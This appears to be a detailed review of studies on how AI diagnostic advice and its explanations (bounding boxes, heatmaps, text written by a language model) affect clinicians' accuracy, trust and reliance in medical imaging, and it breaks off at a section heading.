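Physicians did very poorly when the advice was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. When the advice was right, they did clearly better with boxes than with the other explanation, but this held for radiologists only when ChestAId displayed low confidence and for the other physicians only when it displayed high confidence.

The difference of 2.5 points with wrong advice could easily be chance. Only 429 of the 1,735 answers concerned wrong advice. Treating these as independent gives a rough 95% interval from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. So when the advice was wrong, boxes could have done no harm, or as much harm as the good they did when it was right. Also, every physician got one of the two kinds of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation.

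#### Measuring reliance without verification

The researchers suspected that boxes worked partly by getting physicians to agree without checking. To measure this, they divided the percentage agreement between a physician's diagnosis and the advice by the seconds the physician spent considering the advice, counting disagreement as negative. A physician who agreed completely would score 10 after 10 seconds and 5 after 20 seconds, while one who rejected the advice outright after 10 seconds would score −10. The researchers call this "simple trust", or "reliance without verification".

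Boxes raised this score by about the same amount for right advice (1.37) and wrong advice (1.32). If they had exposed errors, the score should have risen for right advice and fallen for wrong advice.

However, the measure combines agreement with speed. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the answers in each group were wrong, so much of the difference in the score probably comes from the four seconds that boxes saved. Physicians may also have checked the advice and still decided faster, because a box marks where to look, while comparing two whole X-rays takes longer. The experiment is good evidence that physicians accepted wrong advice faster with boxes, but it provides little evidence that more of them accepted it.

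The physicians rated the advice as about equally useful with either explanation and were about equally confident in their diagnoses, so a hospital would not have detected the difference in their behaviour by surveying them.

### A real network and a real heatmap

Radiologists made ChestAId's explanations. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues instead trained a network and explained its actual output. The network used MRI scans to classify gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as either glioblastoma, the most aggressive form, or lower-grade. The researchers tested 16 explanation methods for faithfulness and chose SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps from many slightly noisy copies of a scan.

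Of the 35 neurosurgeons and trainees recruited in Canada, 29 finished the task. Each read 25 scans, and the network was right about 22 of them. The doctors graded each scan first without help, then after seeing the network's answer, and again after seeing the heatmap.

| Stage | Average accuracy | Scans right out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 82.5% | 20.6 |
| With the network's answer | 87.7% | 21.9 |
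| With the answer and the heatmap | 88.5% | 22.1 |

Seeing the network's answer helped doctors, but adding the heatmap raised the average number of scans they graded correctly by only 0.2, which could easily be chance (p = 0.35). A doctor who copied the network every time would have got 22 scans right. Jin and colleagues found that doctors changed their grade only when the network disagreed with them, and attribute most of the improvement to doctors' grades moving closer to the network's. With or without the heatmap, doctors and the network together did not outperform the better of the two working alone.

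According to Jin and colleagues, the heatmaps did not help doctors spot errors because they gave no explicit reasons, context or descriptions of clinical features. A patch of colour on a tumour shows that the region affected the network's prediction, but a neurosurgeon wants to know how the network interpreted it.

Doctors also rated from 0 to 10 how well each heatmap agreed with their own judgement. The researchers show four examples, chosen to cover right and wrong answers with high and low agreement. The heatmaps for the two right answers scored 7.3 and 3.1 on average, and those for the two wrong answers scored 4.1 and 6.7. Because they chose these examples deliberately, the scores don't show how often plausible heatmaps accompany wrong answers. The researchers also question the recorded grade of the scan whose heatmap scored 6.7, so the network may have been right about that one.

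This was a weak test of whether heatmaps expose errors. Each doctor saw at most three wrong answers, and saw the heatmap only after committing to a grade twice, which may have made them less likely to change their mind again.

### Rejecting good advice

Doctors also lose accuracy by ignoring correct advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, conclude that this was a bigger problem than following wrong advice when doctors looked for bleeding inside the skull. Their 125 participants, from 10 countries, were radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees. Each reviewed 50 patients' head CT scans in three separate sessions, one without AI, one with the AI's answer, and one with the answer and annotations on the scan. This crossover design compares each reader's performance across the three sessions,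 so differences in skill between groups cannot explain the results.

Under-reliance was associated with high uncertainty, so it seems that many doctors rejected good advice when they most needed it. Annotations reduced under-reliance and made the doctors more accurate and more confident, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding, but they did not save reading time. They also did not solve the problem; Gaube and colleagues call for remedies that go beyond current explanation methods.

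*Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI and endoscopy. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. The advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and rejecting good advice was more common and more damaging than accepting bad advice.

None of this contradicts the experiment in 13 states. The total harm from each kind of mistake depends on how often the AI is right and how people respond when it is wrong. If an AI rarely errs, its users have few chances to accept wrong advice and many chances to reject good advice. A hospital can't apply the conclusion about head scans to a program with a different error rate.

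### Mammograms where heatmaps halved the errors

The strongest result in favour of heatmaps comes from an experiment in Milan, led by Filippo Pesapane, on how radiologists respond to wrong advice about mammograms (described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*). Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with an AI's recommendation, and finally with both the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap.

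The researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. The categories came from a scale like BI-RADS, which radiologists use to report how suspicious a mammogram looks. In half of these cases, the radiologist saw the recommendation before deciding. In the other half, the radiologist saw it after a first reading, and the researchers counted how often radiologists abandoned a correct reading for the wrong recommendation.

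| When the wrong advice appeared | Misled without a heatmap | Misled with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

On the unaltered cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps and 86.2% alone, so they had not simply stopped using the AI's advice. At face value, this is what we would expect if heatmaps exposed errors.

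However, the heatmaps always came last. By then the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had already used the AI for a whole phase. Some of the improvement may come from practice, but no group did the third phase without heatmaps, so we can't tell how much.

How the researchers created the errors may matter more. AuntMinnieEurope mentions changes to the recommendations but none to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps still came from the network's original calculation, they did not explain the wrong advice. Suppose the network rated a mass highly suspicious and the researchers lowered the recommendation by a category. The heatmap would still be bright over the mass, and the radiologist could notice the mismatch. When the network itself makes a mistake, the heatmap and the recommendation come from the same mistaken calculation, so there may be no mismatch to notice.

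AuntMinnieEurope lists further limitations. The study took place at one centre, half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a deployed system would be. The result shows that something in the third phase made radiologists harder to mislead. Another experiment is needed to test whether a heatmap would do the same for a network's real errors.

### Why the results differ

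#### Invented errors and real ones

ChestAId had the opposite problem to the Milan study. Radiologists wrote its wrong suggestions and then made explanations to support them, so a physician who got a wrong diagnosis also saw an expert's best argument for it, which is often more convincing than a real heatmap.

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, used a real network's diagnoses and heatmaps, including its mistakes. Sixty-nine physicians each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays: three with no help, three with the AI's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and an optional heatmap, and three with the diagnosis and four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed as showing the diagnosed disease. The AI was wrong about a third of the X-rays.

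| Help | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four similar X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The top row shows that physicians did badly on the X-rays that the AI got wrong even when they had no AI advice, probably because those X-rays were hard. Solomon and colleagues at one point take the gap between the two columns as a sign that physicians trust the AI too much, but they also acknowledge that the difficulty of the X-rays could explain it. In their data, wrong advice did not measurably lower accuracy, and adding a heatmap changed almost nothing.

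The figures for wrong advice are imprecise, with confidence intervals of roughly 14 points either way, but they show why an experiment with real errors needs unaided readings of the same images. Without the top row, the 25% would look like ChestAId's 23.6%, which the wrong advice did cause.

#### How often the AI is wrong

In most of these experiments, the AI erred far more often than any hospital would tolerate. ChestAId was wrong a quarter of the time, the network in Solomon and colleagues' study a third of the time, and the AI in Milan at least 30% of the time. The glioma-grading network came closest to a realistic product's error rate, with three errors in 25. In the invented screening programme, by contrast, about one in 900 unflagged results is wrong.

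Frequent AI errors don't always make readers cautious, so experiments that include many errors don't necessarily underestimate over-reliance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment, without explanations, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. A supposed AI was right about the first ten, to establish its credibility, and wrong about 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Readers can learn caution from frequent errors only if they notice them. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

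#### Marking a finding and showing an influence

Boxes and heatmaps, both called "visual explanations", give a reader different information. A box labelled "pneumonia" indicates that the patient has pneumonia in that area, so a physician who looks there and sees clear lung has a reason to reject the advice. A heatmap shows which areas of the image influenced the software's output, and the physician can't refute that by looking at the lung.

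This probably explains some of the difference in results. Annotations helped on difficult head scans that showed bleeding, and boxes helped on chest X-rays when the advice was right. In both cases, the mark could point readers to a real abnormality that was easy to overlook. The heatmaps added little for the neurosurgeons, who could presumably see where the tumour was and needed help grading it.

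It also means that a good result for annotations is not evidence that heatmaps work, so the head-scan study does not support a supplier's claims for a heatmap. And when an AI has overlooked the disease, it has found nothing to mark.

### Catching errors or speeding acceptance

Three of the experiments allow a direct comparison of accuracy under both kinds of advice.

| Experiment | Comparison | Difference with right advice | Difference with wrong advice |
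|---|---|---|---|
| 13 US states | Image-based explanations against none | +1.5 points (standard model) | +2.3 points (biased model) |
| Solomon and colleagues | Heatmap against none | +1 point | −2 points |
| ChestAId | Boxes against example images | +7.5 points | −2.5 points |

The largest gain in the last column is 2.3 points and is not statistically significant, so the column lacks the clear gains we would expect if explanations helped people catch errors. It has only two small losses, neither distinguishable from chance. If explanations made people accept everything more readily, the losses should match the gains in the column beside it.

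ChestAId fits the second account best, but the boxes seem to have done more than make physicians more likely to accept any advice. If everyone who was right after right advice had accepted it, and everyone who was wrong after wrong advice had accepted that too, then boxes multiplied the odds of accepting right advice by about 2.2. The same effect on wrong advice would have lowered accuracy after wrong advice to about 14%, but the researchers observed 23.6%. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that boxes worked partly by helping physicians see what was on the X-ray.

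Evidence on explanations of tabular data gives the acceptance account more support. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 41 physicians and pharmacists who considered chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when given explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

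In the large chest X-ray test by Chapagai and colleagues, the heatmaps for correct flags and false alarms mostly concentrated on the chest to a similar degree, which is another reason to doubt that heatmaps do much to expose errors. Where right and wrong answers have similar maps, a heatmap can only raise or lower a reader's acceptance of both together.

Current evidence suggests that annotations locating a real finding help doctors accept right advice. The evidence that heatmaps help doctors catch a network's own errors is weak, because it comes mainly from the Milan study, in which the researchers added the errors afterwards. For images, there is also little support for the common warning that explanations lead doctors to accept more wrong advice. Doctors accepted wrong advice faster when shown boxes, but it is unclear whether they accepted it more often.

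### The quality of the evidence

Most research on image explanations does not test wrong advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median study had ten clinicians. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk, partly because they automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk.

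The results look much better for attitudes than for safety. Of 33 studies that directly measured trust or confidence, 24 reported an improvement. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations reduce the uncritical acceptance of wrong predictions. Two found a reduction, two found a negative effect, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Both studies that found a reduction used explanations designed for that purpose, one by slowing the clinician down and the other by presenting contrasting arguments. In one of the two negative studies, clinicians accepted the wrong prediction in 86% of the cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified.

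More trust is an ambiguous result. Rosenbacke and colleagues found ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, three found no significant effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists staged lung cancers with a simulated AI, and all three kinds of explanation made them more willing to adopt it. They also said the explanations helped them confirm or challenge the AI's recommendations, but this self-reported benefit does not show that they caught more errors.

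In their review, Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeon study among those where accuracy improved, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. But 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came from the network's answer, before anyone saw a heatmap. They acknowledge this elsewhere in the review, but a reader who relies only on their tally of positive studies will credit heatmaps with the whole improvement.

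Almost all of this work took place outside normal care. Ud Din and colleagues identify one low-risk study that tested an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps in an emergency department's live workflow. The model was accurate, but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. Effects measured in experiments, good or bad, may therefore be larger than those in a busy hospital.

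## Written explanations and differences between users

A heatmap of a mole highlights the areas that influenced the software's answer, but the reader has to work out why they did. A written explanation can state that the mole's border is irregular and that irregular borders suggest melanoma. The reader can check these claims, which should make errors easier to catch. But the explanation is also an argument for the answer, and a language model can write such an argument for any answer it is given, including a wrong one.

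*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests two more reasons why text may be persuasive. A fluent account feels complete, so readers may think they understand the case better than they do. Text that mentions an irregular border may also lead them to see an ambiguous border as irregular. The researchers did not test either idea directly, but they compared text with pictures for both right and wrong advice, as an earlier study had done with chest X-rays.

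### Text, heatmaps and both together

The earlier study, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), recruited 85 doctors and medical students. It sought people who had some training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. Participants saw 20 X-rays with only the suggestion, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. The same network made all the suggestions, 70% of which were right, though participants believed they were using four different AIs.

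The text came from a model that had learned from radiologists' reports and wrote its explanation to fit the suggested finding. Three radiologists rated how medically correct each explanation was, not how faithfully it described the software's calculation. The researchers then split the explanations at the median rating and named each combination.

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
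|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing | Misleading |
| Right advice | Confusing | Convincing |

An explanation can be fairly correct even when the AI's advice is wrong, because the features it describes may really be on the X-ray. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs. The radiologists rated the explanations highly, and participants who saw the explanations were more likely to agree with the AI.

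The four versions did not differ significantly in accuracy over all the X-rays, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, participants who had only text were 6.2 points less accurate than with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Misleading text made them 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with only text than with heatmaps and 5.7 points more accurate than with both. Text seems to have made people agree with the AI more often, largely regardless of the explanation's quality. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had only text and 63.8% on average with the other versions.

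Text helped more when combined with a heatmap. For revealing and convincing explanations, where the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, estimated accuracy in the study's statistical model was about 84% with both text and a heatmap, 79% with a heatmap alone, 77% with no explanation and 76.5% with text alone. (Elsewhere the paper gives the gain for both over no explanation as 4.3 points instead of 6.3.) For misleading and confusing explanations, heatmaps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. The combination lowered it by 3.9 points, which could be due to chance.

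Participants tended to prefer the version that made them most likely to accept wrong advice. About 78% ranked text alone first or second among the four versions, while 23% ranked heatmaps that high. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text. A hospital that chose a version by asking its doctors would therefore probably choose text alone. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between trust and performance among 22 general practitioners who diagnosed lung disease. The doctors trusted highlighted text more than decision trees, flowcharts or tables, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. However, the test was easy. Accuracy was 95.5% even with the less reliable AI, so no format could have improved it much.

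The AI in Kayser and colleagues' experiment always proposed a finding, so every wrong suggestion was a false alarm. The results therefore show that text can lead people to accept a disease that is not there, but the experiment did not test whether text can as easily lead them to believe a disease is absent, which is the error behind a missed case.

### Lay people judging moles

Xu and colleagues' experiments, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, included both missed cases and false alarms by the AI. In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's answer and confidence either alone or with a heatmap, similar images that had the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V.

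The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnostic AI's answer and told it to explain the reasons for that answer, so it never argued against a wrong one. They found that it rarely invented features but often applied ambiguous criteria to features that were only partly present. In one case, the diagnostic AI had called a harmless but unusual mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match.

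| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With written text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The more an explanation helped when the AI was right (first column), the more harm it did when the AI was wrong (second column), as we would expect if explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the AI. Text had the largest loss in the second column, significantly larger than that of the bare answer.

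Text still had the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare answer, text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better or worse AI, text would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A trial that reported only average accuracy would favor text for almost any usable system, even though text lowers accuracy the most in the cases the system gets wrong.

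The average also doesn't show that, in this experiment, the AI mostly reduced false alarms and did little to reduce missed cancers. With its help, people correctly recognised about 11 percentage points more of the harmless moles but only about half a point more of the melanomas, and that half-point gain could easily be chance.

People also found it hard to judge the quality of the text. When the AI was right, poor written explanations raised accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than poor explanations of the other two kinds. When the AI was wrong, written explanations made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made it sound more confident, so more cautious text might have done less harm.

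### Doctors and medical students

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They saw photographs of skin diseases and typed in their three most likely diagnoses, without a list of options. Unaided, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The AI's answer without an explanation raised it most, by 25.8 points, and text explanations raised it least, by 17.7, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

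When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by no more than about two points, whatever explanation they saw. But they were right about only one image in nine, so they could have followed a great deal of wrong advice without a visible drop. The lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. The doctors' small change is therefore weak evidence that they caught the AI's errors, which is how Zewe reports it in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article.

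Xu and colleagues gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task. A larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were right only about images that the AI also got right. This measure doesn't clearly separate deferring to the AI from not knowing the answer. Suppose a doctor ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of being right about any image. If the AI is wrong about two images, she has a 78% chance of also being wrong about both, in which case she counts as deferential. The students may have deferred more, or they may have known less dermatology. The same problem weakens the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI's answer.

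Experts may still use explanations differently from less experienced users. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, Xu says experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as evidence for the AI's answer.

One result for doctors favours written explanations. Without AI, doctors' confidence in a diagnosis had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.08), but with written explanations the correlation was 0.49. When the AI was wrong, written explanations still improved the match between confidence and accuracy, while the other versions made it worse. The researchers suggest that doctors were wary of the text and therefore thought harder. The result doesn't measure trust in the AI, but it suggests that an explanation can help people judge their own answers without making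 those answers more accurate.

The researchers also varied whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Among doctors with written explanations, the share classified as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. The published abstract, as listed by Stanford University, says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

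### When more explanation went with lower accuracy

More detailed explanations do not always help experts, even when the explanations aren't in prose. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) tested 28 US clinicians, 17 of them radiologists. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first without AI and then with four versions of an AI that was about 81% accurate. Each version added to the one before, and the clinicians judged ten images with each.

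| What the AI showed | Accuracy | Average trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested diagnosis | 73.6% | 3.03 |
| With the probability of each diagnosis | 74.1% | 2.98 |
| With the tumour's location as well | 66.3% | 3.09 |
| With areas of high and low confidence as well | 66.8% | 2.89 |

Clinicians were more accurate with every version of the AI than without it, but their accuracy fell by about seven points once the AI marked the tumour's location. Their trust hardly changed, and none of the differences was significant. If the fall was real, their trust ratings did not reflect it, since trust was highest for the version with which they were least accurate.

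The explanations may not have caused the fall in accuracy. Everyone saw the four versions in the same order, so the clinicians may have been tired by the third. Each set also had only ten images, so replacing one image of average difficulty with one that nobody got right would lower accuracy by 7.4 points, which is the size of the whole effect.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a second paper on the same 28 clinicians, looks at the probabilities. When the AI's confidence was below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer, as a designer would want. The paper also concludes that high confidence led to over-reliance, because accuracy fell by 1.5 points when confidence was high (p = 0.020). Accuracy fell more when confidence was low, by 8.7 points, but the paper reports that fall as not significant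 (p = 0.675).

Those two p-values appear to be swapped. As reported, they imply that the estimate for low confidence was about 30 times less precise than that for high confidence, although the two were about equally precise for trust, agreement and time. If they were swapped, the evidence for over-reliance would disappear, and the remaining finding would be that clinicians did worse on images the AI was unsure about, perhaps because those images were harder.

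### Deliberately faulty explanations

A more direct way to test an explanation's effect is to keep the advice the same and make the explanation worse. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with software that recommends insulin doses. The software's explanations are attributions, which list the ten items that most affected the dose, such as a recent blood glucose reading or the combined effect of a reading and an earlier injection.

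Eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with the recommended dose and its explanation, at least a week apart. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommendation, and 0.89 with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation could not be distinguished from chance. Their confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 with the recommendation and 8.5 with the explanation. Accuracy improved significantly only among the four junior clinicians.

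For ten cases, the researchers replaced the real explanation with a faulty one without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the items and their effects, so that a high glucose reading might appear to lower the dose. Experts checked that none of the resulting explanations was medically plausible. With these explanations, the AI's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians did worst.

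Most of these explanations were probably "confusing" in Kayser and colleagues' terms, because the recommended dose was usually reasonable. The result suggests that a bad explanation can make people reject good advice. However, the measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who became less sure after seeing a nonsensical explanation would lose points, even if she kept the right dose and had good reason to be suspicious. Because the test had only eight clinicians and ten cases, it is better evidence that an explanation's content matters than of how much harm a faulty explanation does.

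### Averages that hide individuals

Most of these results are averages over many users, and an average can stay the same while individuals change a great deal. For example, if explanations raise five reviewers' accuracy from 70% to 80% and lower five others' from 80% to 70%, the average stays at 75% and the explanations appear to have no effect. A hospital that gave explanations only to the first five would raise the average to 80%.

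Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) found large differences between users in a University of Oxford study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and an obstetrics trainee estimated fetal age from ultrasound images by eye, which was unfamiliar because they normally take measurements. They judged 65 images without AI, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation showing which parts of the scan resembled parts of earlier scans.

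Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate. When they also saw explanations, it was 14.3 days, which was not significantly lower. The model's own average error was 9.4 days. On average, participants agreed with the model about as often with explanations as without, but for some individuals the rate of agreement changed a lot.

| Participant | Agreement with the model's estimate shown | Agreement with explanations added |
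|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 98% |
| 1 | 29% | 37% |
| 4 and 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 97% | 69% |
| Average of all ten | 70% | 73% |

Some participants' estimates became less accurate with explanations. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who had improved, with a correlation of 0.74. But nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age, years of experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. With ten participants, they could have detected only a very strong relationship, so this doesn't rule out an effect of expertise, but a hospital can't assume its senior staff will be the ones who use explanations well.

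Trust did not change in line with accuracy here either. With explanations, participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates, while their trust in the model stayed about the same or fell a little. Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which they define as relying on the model when its estimate is closer to the truth than the participant's, and not relying on it when its estimate is further away. Appropriate reliance was 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, and the difference was again not significant.

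A larger study found a similar spread. According to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with plain AI support to 82.7%, but 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

We can't conclude that explanations harmed all 20 people. Suppose a reviewer always has a 75% chance of being right, and judges 20 cases with explanations and 20 different cases without. Even if the explanations have no effect, her two scores will differ by about 11 points on average. Researchers would have to test each person several times under both conditions to find out who is worse off. The biggest changes in the Oxford study, measured over 65 images, are too large to be this kind of noise. But everyone saw the explanations last, so practice, fatigue or a change of strategy may have contributed.

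### Written accounts of missed cases

None of these experiments gave staff a written explanation of a miss they already knew about, so what follows is inference. The main danger is that a safety lead will read an explanation and believe the wrong cause. Suppose a language model writes that the software missed a patient because she was 34 and had a normal blood count. A doctor who checked both facts might find them correct. But if the real cause was a drug she took that hides a key symptom, the safety lead will start to doubt the system for young patients and keep trusting it for people who take the drug.

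Staff are probably best at catching errors in the parts of an explanation that they know about. A physician can judge whether a drug hides a symptom, but may have to trust the claim that the training data contained few similar patients. A data reviewer may be able to check the claim about the data but not the one about the drug. Splitting the explanation into separate claims and sending each to someone who can check it would be more sensible than relying on the most senior reader to notice a mistake.

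The results on order are another reason for readers to record their own view of a miss before they see the written explanation. The results on combined explanations suggest showing it beside the patient's margin and a comparison with detected patients, so that readers can check it against them. Faulty explanations seem to put junior staff at the most risk, so someone should test the proposed cause of a miss before they see the explanation.

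Evaluations of such explanations should track each reviewer's trust separately. After reading the same explanation, one reviewer might stop retesting people who take the drug, while another starts retesting everyone. Their average trust could stay the same even though both have moved away from what the evidence supports.

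## Misses that come with no output to explain

When software raises a false alarm on a mammogram, it usually marks a spot that the radiologist can examine and dismiss. But a missed cancer usually leaves the radiologist with no box, heatmap or sentence to check, so they must search the whole image to discover the mistake.

Readers also get far less practice at catching misses. In the invented programme, about 25 of every 26 flags are false alarms, so anyone who checks flags soon learns to doubt them. Only about one in 900 unflagged results is wrong, so someone who checks those could work for weeks without finding a miss and would reasonably come to trust them.

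### Reading an image that the AI calls normal

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested both kinds of error. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, an invented AI labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal", and it was wrong about eight healthy patients and four with cancer. The researchers told the radiologists whether the AI's result would stay in the patient's file or be deleted. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious region on every X-ray labelled "abnormal".

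One radiologist saw through the cover story, so the results cover the other five.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI's label was "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the label was "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Without AI, the radiologists hardly ever missed these four cancers, so the tumours were not especially hard to see. When the same cancers came with an AI label of "normal", the radiologists missed them between a fifth and a third of the time.

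The boxes seem to have reduced the misses (p = 0.04), although no box marked a missed cancer. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved effort on the flagged X-rays and left radiologists with more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice could also explain the improvement. The gap between 33.0% and 20.7% is also small, equal to two or three of the 20 readings in each session (five radiologists reading four cancers each).

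If a mark mainly helps readers reject false alarms, the boxes should have helped most in the last column of the table. But the figure there fell from 86.0% to 80.5%. The paper lists this fall among its key findings, although it could easily be chance (p = 0.19). A follow-up scan is a cautious choice, and a box around a doubtful shadow may make readers more reluctant to decide against the scan.

Telling radiologists that the AI's result would be deleted reduced unnecessary scans (p = 0.03), but the effect on misses was not significant (p = 0.13). The researchers think that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when a disagreement would be on record, though nobody in the experiment faced a real lawsuit. Staff who monitor the AI need its results to explain a miss later, so a hospital that deleted them from the patient's file would have to store them elsewhere.

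#### The same readers on misses and false alarms

A study with real software found a clearer difference between the two kinds of error. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial program that marked any region it scored at least 10 out of 100. The set included 14 cancers that the program missed and 14 false alarms in healthy women.

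On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the AI's false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The readers always worked without AI first, so practice may explain some of the gain in specificity, but it is unlikely to explain the loss of sensitivity.

The scores beside the marks may have helped with the false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's mammogram with three AI marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on it without AI, and two did so with AI. A low score indicates weak evidence, but a missed cancer has no mark and therefore no score.

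Readers also seem to search less where the AI marks nothing. On the missed cancers, Taib and colleagues recorded 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a separate eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, which is efficient when the cancer is in a flagged area. *The message matters* cites experiments with older computer aids in which people missed more cancers when the aid left them unmarked, or marked the wrong place, than when they had no aid.

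Taib's team advises suppliers to prioritize reducing misses, because readers can dismiss false alarms, but to do so without adding marks. These aims conflict because the simplest way to reduce misses is to lower the threshold, which adds marks. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on those with none.

### Experience and second readers

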